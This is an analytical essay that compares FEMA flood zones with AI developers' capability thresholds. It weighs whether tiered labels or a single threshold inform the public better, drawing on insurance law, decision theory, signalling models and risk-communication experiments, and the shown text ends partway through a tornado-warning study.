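# Tiers or a single threshold: what flood zones teach about public warnings for AI capabilities

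## What flood zones and AI capability levels are

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) divides land into flood zones according to how likely it is to flood. It publishes maps of the zones, which lenders, builders and local governments use to work out where flood insurance is compulsory and where stricter building rules apply. AI capability levels are newer. Several companies that build the most advanced AI models describe these levels in advance, then test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, and compare the results with the levels. When a model reaches a level, the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards, and the company often announces that the model has reached it.

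Flood zones and AI capability levels both divide a continuous scale into a few labelled classes, at points called thresholds. With a single threshold, a house or an AI model is either over it or not. Two thresholds make three ordered classes, or tiers, and each further threshold adds one more. A flood zone is the area on a map that falls within one tier.

### How FEMA draws the map

The maps serve the National Flood Insurance Program, which Congress created in 1968. The programme offers flood insurance in towns and counties that agree to regulate building on flood-prone land. Over 22,000 communities take part, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program*. Congress renews the programme for short periods, and the latest extension runs to 11 December 2026, according to *Flood Insurance Deadline Moved to Dec.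 11* (2026).

To map a river's flood zones, hydrologists take its highest flow from each year on record, fit a statistical curve to those values, and use the curve to find the flow that the river has a 1% chance of reaching or exceeding in any one year. Then they model where that much water would spread and how high it would reach. That height is the base flood elevation. The edge of the flooded area is the 1% line, and most people know the land inside it as the 100-year floodplain. Communities can appeal a draft map, and an update can take three to five years or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)*.

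FEMA calls the land inside the line the Special Flood Hazard Area. The Code of Federal Regulations, in *44 CFR Part 59* (2021), defines it as land with "a 1 percent or greater" chance of flooding in any given year. Because of the words "or greater", the area includes both a riverside plot that floods every decade and a plot at the very edge.

Most maps also show a second line, further out, for the flood with a 0.2% chance of happening in any year, called the 500-year flood. The two lines divide the land into three tiers, which FEMA labels with letters.

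| Label | Land | Chance of flooding in any year | Insurance duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| V types (V, VE) | Coast inside the 1% line, with storm waves | 1% or more | Yes |
| A types (A, AE, AO, AH, A99, AR) | The rest of the land inside the 1% line | 1% or more | Yes |
| Shaded X (B on older maps) | Mostly land between the 1% and 0.2% lines | Mostly 0.2% to 1% | No |
| Unshaded X (C on older maps) | Land beyond the 0.2% line | Under 0.2% | No |
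| D | Land where FEMA has made no flood study | Unknown | No |

Most of the extra letters do not rank the hazard. Under the definitions in the Code of Federal Regulations (*Communities Eligible for the Sale of Insurance*, 2021), A and AE differ only in whether FEMA has worked out how high the water would rise. AO and AH mark shallow flooding, one to three feet deep. A99 covers land where a levee or dam is far enough along to count as finished for insurance purposes, and AR covers land whose old flood protection has lost its accreditation and is being repaired. Engineers and insurers need these distinctions, but residents can't read the letters as a scale from bad to worse.

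Shaded X also covers several kinds of land. The map key from the Indiana Department of Homeland Security lists four: the area between the two lines, places where the 1% flood would be less than a foot deep, places that drain less than a square mile, and land behind a levee that would hold back the 1% flood. For land behind a levee, "moderate" describes the hazard while the levee is standing.

Even FEMA has mixed up the two kinds of X zone. FloodSmart's *What are Flood Zones and Maps?*, on the flood insurance programme's consumer website, defines B and shaded X as moderate risk and C and unshaded X as low risk, but a short list further down mistakenly swaps the two.

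### What 1% a year comes to

An annual chance of 1% sounds small, and it adds up. If p is the chance of a flood in one year, the chance of a dry year is 1 − p. If that chance stays the same and each year is independent of the last, the chance of n dry years in a row is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one flood in that time is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The usual choice for n is 30, the length in years of a standard American mortgage. At the 1% line, P = 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. At the 0.2% line, P = 1 − 0.998^30, or about 6%. By the same formula, the chance of at least one 100-year flood in a century is about 63%, so such a flood does not reliably come once every hundred years.

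The 26% chance of flooding over 30 years applies to a building whose lowest floor sits exactly at the base flood elevation, according to the National Research Council's *Tying Flood Insurance to Flood Risk for Low-Lying Structures in the Floodplain* (2015). A building with a lower floor faces a much higher chance. A house with a 10% chance of flooding each year has about a 96% chance of flooding at least once over 30 years. FloodSmart nonetheless gives 26% as the chance for V zones as a whole.

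Just outside the line, a house with a 0.9% annual chance has about a 24% chance of flooding during a 30-year mortgage. The label therefore changes completely at the line, even though the hazard is nearly the same on both sides. The National Research Council puts the chance of a fire over the same 30 years at 1% to 2%. Even at the far edge of shaded X, the chance of a flood is 6%, several times the chance of a fire, and hardly any homeowner would go without fire insurance.

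### One line with the force of law

The flood map has several lettered zones, but only one boundary on it can cost a homeowner money by law. Where the federal programme offers flood insurance, the U.S. Code bars federally regulated lenders from making, increasing, extending or renewing a loan on a building in an area of "special flood hazards" unless the building has flood insurance. The policy must match the outstanding loan or the programme's maximum cover, whichever is less. If a borrower has no policy 45 days after the lender gives notice, the lender must buy one and may charge the borrower for it. The law exempts only very small, short-term loans, some state-owned property, and detached buildings, such as sheds, that nobody lives in.

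The regulations impose this duty in every A and V zone and in a few rarer zones for mudslides and erosion, but not in X or D zones. The minimum federal building rules follow the same boundary. In *Charting unknown waters*, the American Flood Coalition counts more than 15 risk categories on the maps and observes that they all reduce to two, inside or outside the Special Flood Hazard Area.

The official warning stops at the 1% line too. The U.S. Code's *Notice requirements* oblige a lender to give the borrower "a warning" that the building is in an area of special flood hazards, and a description of the duty to insure. They don't require this notice for a house in shaded X. FloodSmart does address people outside the line, and points out that one in three flood insurance claims comes from low- and moderate-risk zones. But it gives the same advice, that insurance is "recommended", for shaded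 X, unshaded X and D.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated in *Flood Insurance* (October 2026) that 43% of properties inside Special Flood Hazard Areas have flood insurance, compared with 2% of properties outside them. The GAO said people buy it mainly because the law requires them to. Using data from First Street, a company that models climate risk, it also estimated that about 13 million high-risk properties lie outside the areas where this requirement applies, partly because the maps generally leave out flooding from heavy rain.

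So a map with several zones works, in law, as a single threshold.

### Why the line is at 1%

Nobody derived the 1% figure from a cost-benefit calculation. The fullest account is in the ASFPM Foundation's *Reducing Flood Losses* (2004), a collection of papers for a meeting of floodplain specialists, for which Michael Robinson of FEMA went through the agency's files. In the 1950s and 1960s, American agencies used different standards. The Tennessee Valley Authority planned for roughly a 50-year flood or larger. The Soil Conservation Service used the 25-year flood in rural areas and the 100-year flood in towns. The US Geological Survey stopped at the 50-year flood because it was reluctant to extrapolate beyond experience to estimate a 100-year flood.

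The 1968 act that created the insurance programme did not set a flood standard. In December of that year, the responsible department paid for a three-day seminar at the University of Chicago, led by the geographer Gilbert White, where one working group discussed what the standard should be. Nick Lally, whose recollections Robinson quotes, wrote that the group talked for about a day and a half and settled on the 100-year flood as "a compromise" that everyone present could support. There was no time for economic analysis. One member wanted to let localities deviate from the standard, but the rest decided not to complicate a new and badly needed programme. John Sheaffer gives a different account in the same collection. He says the seminar had no data on 100-year floods, but the number had "a nice sound" and would give people an impression of safety.

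At Senate hearings in 1973, communities attacked the 1% standard as ruinously strict. Savannah testified that floods had cost it $10 million since 1900 and that complying would cost between $100 million and $700 million. Others proposed using the 50-year flood, the worst flood on record, or a flexible standard instead. Jon Kusler, who testified in support of the 1% standard, worried that it might be too lax. The committee found it reasonable, which largely settled the matter. When the White House budget office ordered a review a decade later, FEMA again did not try to weigh costs against benefits. It concluded that no better standard was available and that switching would not be worth the money.

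Officials worried early that people would misunderstand the phrase "100-year flood", and in 1976 the programme's regulations replaced it with "base flood", though the old name remained in use everywhere else. In the late 1970s, federal guidelines introduced a stricter standard, the 500-year flood, for "critical actions" such as siting hospitals or storing hazardous materials. The outer line therefore has some official use, but it does not affect ordinary households.

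The line also marks only how often flooding occurs, not how much damage it does. Knight, a research engineer at the University of Maryland, complained to E&E News in *The myth of the 100-year flood* that a condition for insurance had become the de facto standard for managing floodplains, and that "it doesn't reflect the risk, it reflects the probability."

### How the price left the zones behind

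From the 1970s, FEMA set premiums mostly by a building's zone and its elevation within that zone, until it phased in Risk Rating 2.0 between October 2021 and April 2023. According to FEMA's *NFIP's Pricing Approach*, the new method prices each building separately, using flood frequency, several types of flooding (river overflow, storm surge, coastal erosion, heavy rain), distance to water, the building's elevation and the cost of rebuilding it. FEMA no longer uses the zone to set prices, although its pricing models still use data from the flood maps. By law, most premiums can rise by no more than 18% a year, so many owners move towards their full price gradually.

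The requirement to buy flood insurance did not change. FloodSmart's *They Have Questions You Need Answers*, written for insurance agents, confirms that lenders still check the map to see whether a building is in the Special Flood Hazard Area. Two neighbours on either side of the 1% line may now get similar quotes for a policy that the law requires only one of them to buy. FEMA has in effect split the old label into a graded price for each building and a yes-or-no answer for the bank.

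### What a capability threshold is

AI companies began to publish comparable schemes in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a policy in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them use capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in a company's policy (also called a framework), at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this approach an if-then commitment: if a model can do a certain thing, the company will take certain measures.

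In outline, a company first works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by guiding a novice through making a pathogen. It describes the ability a model would need to do this, then tests its models, trying to draw out everything they can do so that it doesn't underestimate them. If a model reaches the described level, the company has to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) against theft and restrict what users can get out of it, for example with filters and monitoring. The company should not put the model on sale until those measures are in place.

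The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each area of risk. For biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a threat without a human once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

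OpenAI's two thresholds make three tiers, as FEMA's do on the flood map. Each of OpenAI's thresholds has its own rule, but for a homeowner with a mortgage, only one of FEMA's does.

The other large difference between flood zones and AI capability levels is how they are measured. A 1% flood is a number, even if the extrapolation behind it is shaky. OpenAI's thresholds are descriptions in words, and somebody has to judge whether a model can give "meaningful" help. Bengio and colleagues note that the companies' frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk thresholds used in aviation and nuclear power. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, or that more testing might show it had, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. The label then means that the company is unsure whether the model has crossed the threshold,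 which is harder to explain to the public than "over" or "under".

The companies also differ in how many levels they use. In the comparison by Bengio and colleagues, Amazon has a single threshold in each area, Microsoft grades models as low, medium, high or critical, and NVIDIA uses scores from 1 to 5. Some companies have since changed their levels. Lawmakers have allowed for these differences. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable "risk tiers", including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

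### Three jobs for one label

A label such as "Zone AE" or "High" can trigger a rule, inform an expert or warn the public. The same label often has to do all three, and a scheme that works well for one purpose may work poorly for another.

A rule needs a line that people can apply easily and consistently. A bank clerk can tell from an address and a map whether the duty to insure applies, and the Chicago group rejected local variations to keep it that simple. OpenAI's High threshold works the same way inside the company, where it determines whether a release has to wait for safeguards.

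Experts can use much more detail than the label gives, and they can look it up. A builder in Zone AE looks up the base flood elevation to see how high the ground floor has to be. An auditor of an AI model will want to know which tests were run, what the scores were, and whether the safeguards were on during testing.

The public warning differs from the other uses because it has to work for people who will probably never check what the label is based on. For floods, it was also something of an afterthought. Slides from the National Academies' *Failing to Communicate* give three reasons for creating the floodplain boundary: to set insurance rates, to create standards for new buildings and to discourage building in the floodplain. Informing households is not among them, yet the boundary "has become our de facto tool to communicate risk". The purposes of the 1973 flood act, as recorded in the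 U.S. Code, do include spreading information about flood-prone areas, as well as making people insure. Still, households hear about a line that officials chose for running an insurance programme, and experts told ABC News, in *FEMA flood maps cause 'misunderstanding' among some homeowners, leaving millions without insurance* (2026), that many people misread it.

AI companies are now in a similar position. They wrote their thresholds to govern their own decisions, but they also use them in announcements to readers who have no part in those decisions and no access to the tests. More tiers could give those readers a better sense of how dangerous a model is and how fast AI capabilities are changing. They could also end up like shaded X, a flood map label that changes nothing for the people who live in the zone. Does the public learn more from several ordered tiers than from a single threshold?

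## What extra tiers can add in theory

Adding tiers never makes a scale worse for readers who interpret every label correctly. Suppose FEMA kept its 1% line and drew another at 4%, splitting the land inside the old line into two tiers. Readers with no use for the new line could treat both tiers as one and act as they would have with the old map.

The statistician David Blackwell made this argument precise. Information source A is more informative than source B if people can do at least as well with A as with B, whatever decision they face. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell showed that this holds whenever a fixed rule, which may include some randomness, can turn A's signals into B's. Merging two tiers into one is such a rule. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he extended the converse to the general case: if no such rule exists, people do better with B in at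 least one decision. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the modern statement, in which people can start from any beliefs and face any losses but must be Bayesian, meaning that they update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

Even for perfect readers, the guarantee holds only if the finer scale keeps the old line. If FEMA replaced the 1% line with lines at 0.2% and 4%, the map would have more tiers, but a lender who needed the 1% line would be worse off. The theorem also covers only one reader at a time. Kamenica, reviewing economists' work on how much information to release, describes cases where a group of rational people does better with less. For example, drivers may spread out more evenly over the roads if they get only a rough picture of the traffic.

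And "never worse" includes "no better". A new line helps only if it separates cases that call for different actions.

### Four groups of homes

In this invented example, homes fall into four equally large groups, with yearly flood chances of 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 6%. A flood costs any of these homes $100,000. A heavy measure, such as raising the house, costs $1,500 a year and removes 90% of the expected loss. A light one, such as moving the boiler and wiring upstairs, costs $200 a year and removes 50%. The table shows the expected yearly cost per home, including the measure and the remaining flood losses.

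| Yearly chance of flooding | Do nothing | Light measure | Heavy measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 | $250 | $1,510 |
| 0.5% | $500 | $450 | $1,550 |
| 2% | $2,000 | $1,200 | $1,700 |
| 6% | $6,000 | $3,200 | $2,100 |

Suppose first that only the heavy measure exists. It is worth buying at a 2% or 6% chance of flooding, but not at 0.1% or 0.5%. A single threshold at 1% separates the homes correctly, and the average cost is ($100 + $500 + $1,700 + $2,100) / 4 = $1,100. Extra tiers would add nothing, because households that knew their exact chance would make the same choices and pay the same.

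Suppose households can also choose the light measure. With one line at 1%, a household inside it knows only that its chance of flooding is either 2% or 6%, so its expected loss is $4,000. The heavy measure reduces its expected cost to $1,900 and the light measure to $2,200, so it buys the heavy one. Households outside the line still do best on average by doing nothing. The average cost therefore stays at $1,100. If the map splits the upper side into "middle" (2%) and "high" (6%), the 2% homes switch to the light measure and save $500 each, and the average falls to $975.

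Exact information would cut the average a little further, to $962.50, because the 0.5% homes would save $50 each with the light measure. Three tiers can achieve the same average if the lines fall at, say, 0.2% and 4%, because each tier then matches one of the three sensible responses (nothing, light, heavy). A fourth tier would change nobody's choice. In general, if the best response gets stronger as the hazard rises, nobody needs more tiers than there are responses worth choosing.

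The best tiers on a single scale are also unbroken stretches of it. *The Extreme Points of Fusions* (2024) considers a person who can sort cases into only a fixed number of categories, and finds that an optimal sorting never has to scatter similar cases across categories. On a single scale, this means each category is an interval, as *Bins* (2026) also notes, though the geometry is much more complex when cases differ in more than one respect.

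Where the line goes can matter more than how many lines there are. A single line at 4% would lower the average to $1,000, because everyone below it would take the light measure and everyone above it the heavy one. That saves $100, compared with the $125 saved by adding a third tier. But it works only if people on the "safe" side of the line take the light measure, and few owners outside today's 1% line even buy flood insurance.

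Each further tier also adds less if the aim is just to give people an accurate idea of the hazard. Suppose cases are spread evenly along a scale and readers guess the middle of whichever tier they hear about. With n equal tiers, their mean squared error is 1/n² of what it would be with no label. The first dividing line removes 75% of the original error, the second another 14% and the third about 5%. Shao (2016), in *Generalized coarse matching*, found a similar pattern when pairing up two populations by sorting each into n classes. The upper limit on the efficiency lost shrinks in proportion to 1/n².

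### When people misread the middle

All of this assumes that people know what the labels mean. Suppose instead that a share q of the 2% households read "middle" as "safe" and do nothing. Households that read the label correctly pay $1,200 instead of the $1,700 they would have paid with a single line at 1%, a saving of $500. Those that misread it pay $2,000, which is $300 more than before. The three tiers stay ahead as long as

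500(1 − q) > 300q,

so the gain is gone once q exceeds 62.5%.

That leaves a lot of room for confusion, but the figure depends heavily on the costs. If the heavy measure cost $1,200 instead of $1,500, correct readers would save only $200 and misreaders would lose $600, so the break-even would be 25%. The figure also depends on what the tiers replace. If they replaced a single line at 4%, and everyone below that line would have taken the light measure, the three tiers would lose their advantage once 12.5% of readers misread them.

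The direction of the mistake matters too. A 2% household that reads "middle" as "high" buys the heavy measure and pays $1,700, so it misses the benefit of the extra tier but is no worse off than with the single line at 1%. An experiment on middle labels therefore needs to record whether people who misread them err towards "safe" or "dangerous".

People who understand the labels but respond to them too weakly can also lose from an extra tier. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example. A person can take a gamble that gains 20 if some statement is true and loses 30 if it is false, so it is worth taking only if the statement is more than 60% likely. They start at 50% and respond to evidence by moving only half as far as they should. Suppose first that they get one of two signals, which should put the probability at 0 or 75%. After the higher signal they believe 62.5%,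 which is too low but still high enough that they correctly take the gamble.

Then suppose that the higher signal splits in two, so that the correct probabilities after the three signals are 0, 62.5% and 87.5%. After the middle signal the gamble is still slightly favourable, but this person puts the probability at only 56% and turns it down. Their average gain falls from 5 to about 4.6, while a perfect reasoner's stays at 5.

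Whitmeyer proves that this result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Among all rules that distort the correct belief in a consistent way, only exact Bayesian updating guarantees that more information never hurts and sometimes helps. People who underreact are never worse off with some information than with none, but people who overreact can be, and their loss can be any size if the stakes are high enough. Real readers of flood maps and AI announcements are surely not perfect Bayesians, so Blackwell's theorem can't settle whether they would benefit from more tiers, and experiments are needed to find out.

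### How a boundary changes what people see

Labels can also distort how people see the scale. In an experiment by Tajfel and Wilkes (1963), people judged the lengths of lines. When the shorter lines had one label and the longer lines had another, people judged the difference in length between the two classes to be larger than they did when the lines had no labels. Labels unrelated to length did not have this effect. There was also some evidence that lines within the same class came to look more alike as people got used to the classes.

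*On the Role of Familiarity with Units of Measurement in Categorical Accentuation* replicated the effect with Belgian and American participants, who estimated lengths in either inches or centimetres. The strength of the effect depended on how familiar they were with the unit. Few people are familiar with annual flood probabilities, and fewer still with degrees of help in making a pathogen, so the effect could differ on those scales.

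If people judge hazards the way they judge lengths, a single line at 1% makes homes at 0.9% and 1.1% look very different, and homes at 2% and 6% look more alike than they are. A second line at 4% would make the difference between the homes at 2% and 6% clearer, but it would also exaggerate the difference between homes at 3.9% and 4.1%. More tiers would therefore help most where cases cluster well away from the new line.

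Researchers could easily test this prediction by showing people the same set of hazards with a single threshold, with several tiers and with no labels, and asking them to estimate each hazard. If contrast affects the estimates, the errors should be largest for pairs of cases just either side of a boundary. But the original experiment used lines that people could see on a card, and it doesn't show that the effect extends to dangers they can't see.

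### Cases that are hard to place

Someone has to assign each case to a tier, and every extra line creates more cases that are close to a line. In the example with four groups of homes, suppose that assessors wrongly label a share e of the 2% homes "high" and the same share of the 6% homes "middle". A household in a mislabelled 2% home buys the heavy measure and pays $500 more than it should. A household in a mislabelled 6% home buys only the light measure and pays $1,100 more than it should. If households take the labels at face value, the tiers lose their advantage over a single line at 1% once e passes 31%.

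Households that know the error rate are better protected. At an error rate of 31%, enough 6% homes are labeled "middle" that the heavy measure becomes the better choice for that tier too. Informed readers would then treat "middle" and "high" as one tier, and would be as well off as they were with one line. So the public needs to know how reliable the sorting is, as well as what the tiers mean. A flood map would show this as a margin of error. An equivalent figure is harder to give for AI, as Anthropic's trouble placing some of its own models suggests.

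Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argues that some of this uncertainty is unavoidable when the categories rely on judgement. In a risk matrix, managers rate a hazard's likelihood and severity on a grid that gives each combination a priority, often a colour from green to red. Cox points out that different users can give opposite ratings to the same risks, and that nobody can objectively put an uncertain consequence into one severity category.

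Cox also objects to how the grid uses the ratings. Quite different risks can share a cell, and a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. But on a single ordered scale, if the tiers hold equal numbers of cases and the sorting is accurate, two tiers correctly rank half of all random pairs, three tiers rank two thirds and four rank three quarters.

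A matrix can also rank a smaller risk above a larger one, which can lead to decisions that Cox calls "worse than useless". Suppose that likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, that anything over 0.5 counts as "high", and that the true risk is their product. A hazard that is low on both is green, and one that is high on only one is yellow. Suppose also that frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, so the two numbers always add up to 0.75. A hazard with 0.375 on each is green, with a true risk of 0.14. A hazard with 0.65 and 0.1 is yellow, with a true risk of 0.065. Every green hazard in this set is at least as large a risk as every yellow one.

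Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) says many people believe that a risk matrix's colours reflect an underlying numerical ranking, which makes these errors dangerous. Flood zones mostly avoid this problem because they rank land by likelihood alone. The problem returns if residents read the zones as a ranking of expected damage. A house that gets a few inches of water every twenty years is in a "higher" zone than a house behind a levee, even though the second house may one day be under ten feet of water. An AI company would face the same problem if it combined a model's ability and the likelihood of misuse into a single level.

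One remedy is to use numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for replacing ranks with value ranges and probability distributions. FEMA could print a flood probability beside each zone label, but AI companies mostly have no comparable number.

### Issuers with a stake in the label

So far the issuer has wanted only to inform people. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed what happens when the issuer also wants something else. In their model, a sender knows where a case falls on a scale, and a receiver acts on the sender's report. The sender wants a somewhat stronger or weaker response than is best for the receiver. The sender can make any report without penalty, and the receiver can't check it but knows about the sender's bias.

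Exact reports can't work under these conditions, because the sender would exaggerate every number and the receiver would stop believing them. Broad tiers can work because the sender could exaggerate only by claiming a higher tier, which would prompt a stronger response than even the sender wants. Crawford and Sobel show that in every equilibrium (where neither side would gain by behaving differently) the sender in effect reveals only which interval the case is in.

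The standard textbook version puts a number on this. The true value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the sender wants a response that is higher than the receiver's ideal by an amount b. At each boundary the sender has to be indifferent between the two neighbouring labels, which makes each tier wider than the one below it by 4b. N tiers fit on the scale only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

A bias of b = 0.02 allows up to five credible tiers, 0.05 allows three, and 0.1 allows only two. At 0.25 or more, readers learn nothing from the labels. A company with a similar bias could publish five levels, but sensible readers would learn no more from them than from the number of tiers its interests make credible.

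The tiers are widest at the end of the scale towards which the sender wants to push readers. If a company wanted its AI models to seem safer than they are, "low risk" would therefore be its vaguest label. The theory implies that readers learn more from an issuer whose interests are closer to theirs, and that they should discount labels that suit the issuer. In their survey of laboratory experiments on such games, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) describe a persistent tendency for people to communicate more than the theory predicts, so the theory may be too pessimistic.

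It may also be too pessimistic about AI companies in particular, because a company that has published its thresholds and run tests takes a risk if it announces something that its own results contradict. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) studies senders who are penalized for departing from a private reference point, such as an auditor's internal score. Even a small penalty can allow communication to come close to full disclosure, though senders then inflate their reports and lose heavily by doing so. The paper also compares a label alone, a number alone, and a label with a number inside it. The combination is best when the two sides' interests differ moderately, but the label alone is better when their interests are close. However, forcing senders to stick closely to their internal scores also passes any noise in those scores on to the public.

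An issuer who wants to tell the public as much as possible may still choose coarse labels. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, consider a certifier that measures quality perfectly and firms that know their own quality and can choose to apply at a cost. If the certifier publishes exact scores, middling firms don't apply, since a mediocre score isn't worth the cost. If it publishes only "pass", they apply, because the public can't tell them apart from better firms.

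If firms' qualities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and applying costs 0.4, only firms above 0.8 apply for exact scores, and the public's mean squared error about all firms is 0.043. A pass mark at 0.5 cuts that error to 0.021. An "honours" scheme, which gives a plain pass between 0.4 and 0.8 and exact scores above that, cuts it to 0.011. Harbaugh and Rasmusen prove that one of these two coarse schemes is always best if the public has the same expectations of every firm. If people already expect more of some firms than others, several letter grades can be best.

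They also predict that compulsory labels should be finer than voluntary ones, because nobody has to be persuaded to take part. They found that only five of 174 voluntary environmental labels from rich countries had exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels did. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives its energy use and expected running cost. These findings fit the prediction, but five compulsory labels is a small sample, and governments may differ from private certifiers in other ways.

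Other motives can produce the same coarseness. In *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor attribute the broad categories of credit ratings to agencies maximising their revenue. They find that these categories may still be good for society, so a coarse scale is not proof of bad faith.

This reasoning applies better to outside testing of AI models than to flood maps. A company might agree to testing more readily if the public result were "below the threshold" rather than an exact score. That reason for a coarse scale disappears where the law compels companies to take part. It also doesn't explain FEMA's single legal line, since landowners can't opt out of the map.

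## Experiments that compare lines, tiers and gradients

Researchers can test whether extra tiers help readers by showing randomly chosen groups different versions of the same hazard information. These experiments measure up to three outcomes, which researchers often don't separate when they report results. Understanding is whether people know what a label means, such as that shaded X mostly stands for a 0.2% to 1% chance of flooding in any year. Judged danger is how likely or how bad they think a flood would be. Action is what they do about the danger, or say they would do. These outcomes can differ, since a homeowner can understand the label, not worry about flooding, and still buy insurance because it is cheap.

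A good format raises worry and action where the hazard is high and lowers them where it is low. A map that makes everyone more worried warns the people in danger but needlessly alarms the rest, so a stronger response is not always better. A study that reports only the average response can miss this difference.

### Flood maps and flood scores

A recent trial of flood maps has this weakness. Dinesh, Dabiri and Behzadan (2025), in *The Influence of Information Source and Modality on Flood Risk Perception*, recruited 796 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks, and randomly split them into five groups. Three groups saw flood maps from FEMA, the federal weather and ocean agency NOAA, or the non-profit Climate Central. A fourth saw Google Maps images with no flood information, and a fifth photographs of real floods. Each person looked at two images from a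 pool covering 260 American locations. They rated, on five-point scales, how severe the flood risk was, how well they understood it, and how likely they would be to buy or rent there, buy flood insurance or take precautions.

People who saw photographs judged the risk to be more severe than people who saw the NOAA, Climate Central or plain maps. No map, including FEMA's, differed significantly from any other. Format accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation in the severity ratings. The five groups did not differ overall in how well they thought they understood the risk, or in any of the four intended actions. Photographs made only some subgroups less willing to buy or rent, including women and people aged 55 or over, though the paper's discussion states this effect without limiting it to them.

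Map design may still make a difference. Every group saw a mixture of locations, and the researchers compared average ratings. A map that helped people tell safe places from dangerous ones would raise some ratings and lower others, so the average might not change. The researchers also didn't check whether people who said they understood a map had read it correctly. The sample was unusual because 71% were men and 95% had experienced a flood. The test statistics for the gender comparison are larger than 796 single answers could produce, so the researchers evidently counted each person's two ratings as independent. This makes differences look more certain than they are.

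An earlier experiment by Houston and colleagues, summarised by Dinesh and colleagues, came closer to comparing a line with a gradient. Some people saw a FEMA map that marked the flooded area in one colour, and others saw a street-scale map shaded by flood depth. Both groups became more aware of where flooding could happen, but those who saw the shaded map ended up more aware. That map was also more detailed, so the shading may not fully explain the difference.

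The largest experiment, reported in *Expecting Climate Change* (Fairweather, Kahn and colleagues, 2024), measured only what people did. The property website Redfin randomly assigned 17.5 million users to two groups for 12 weeks from October 2020. One group saw First Street's flood score for every home, from 1 to 10, with labels from "minimal" to "extreme". They could also click to see the chance of a flood over periods of up to 30 years. The other group saw the same pages without the flood section. Redfin put the score about two-thirds of the way down the page and did not advertise it.

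Across all users, the score had no significant effect on which homes people looked at. But registered users who had been browsing high-risk homes before the trial viewed homes with flood scores 4.7% lower than those viewed by similar users without the information, and the gap grew to about 12% by the ninth week. When these users made offers, they chose homes with scores 57% lower, although that estimate has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. They were no more or less likely to make an offer. People who had been browsing low-risk or medium-risk homes didn't detectably change their searches.

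A high-risk home also sold for about $7,000 (1.7%) less if every Redfin user who looked at it could see its score than if none could.

So a ten-point score, even well down a busy web page, can change which home people buy. But the trial compared the score with no flood information, so it doesn't show whether ten levels work better than two. First Street's model also identifies many risky homes that FEMA's maps miss, and the effect on searches was larger among people who hadn't been looking at homes in FEMA's high-risk zones. Much of the effect therefore probably came from new information about particular homes, and a plain "high risk" flag from the same model might have worked as well. To find out, Redfin would have needed a third group that saw only the flag.

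Another reason for caution is that the main result concerns one subgroup, people browsing high-risk homes. *Expecting Climate Change* (Metcalfe, 2024), the trial's entry in a public registry, gives January 2021 as the end date. The team therefore registered the trial at least three years after it finished, so readers can't use the registry to check whether the team had always planned to focus on that subgroup.

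People who already own a risky home may be harder to persuade. Fairweather and colleagues cite a survey experiment by Conell-Price and Mulder (2024), who gave homeowners First Street's estimate for their own property. Owners who had underestimated their risk did not change their minds.

### What people read into a single outline

Tornado warnings allow a closer comparison between a line and tiers. When forecasters at the US National Weather Service think a tornado is imminent, they draw a polygon on the map. Everyone inside it gets the same warning, even though the chance of being hit varies from place to place. The polygon is a single threshold, and for over a decade researchers have been testing maps that would replace it with bands of probability.

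People imagine their own gradient of risk when they see the outline of a tornado warning. In *Perceptions and expected immediate reactions to tornado warning polygons*, 155 people looked at 15 invented warnings and estimated the chance of a tornado at different points. They gave the highest chance to the middle of the outline, a lower one to places just inside the edge, and a still lower one, though not zero, to places just outside.

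Researchers disagree about whether the middle is the most dangerous part. Senkbeil, Sherman-Morris and colleagues (2022), in *Tornado Radar Images and Path Directions*, say that most people correctly believe it is. Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating Uncertainty Information in a Dynamic Decision Environment*, call the same belief a common mistake.

The biggest tornado experiment, reported by McPherson, Thomas and Klockow in *SSWR Grant Final Report NA12OAR4590118* (2015), measured how such guesses affect decisions. The team recruited a sample of Americans balanced to match the census, analysed the answers of 5,564 of them, and later published the results in *Cartographic Design for Improved Decision Making* (2020). Each participant played an airport manager in 96 invented storms. They could protect the airport and lose some revenue, or stay open and risk losing twice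 as much if a tornado struck. It therefore paid to protect the airport only when the chance of a tornado was at least 50%.

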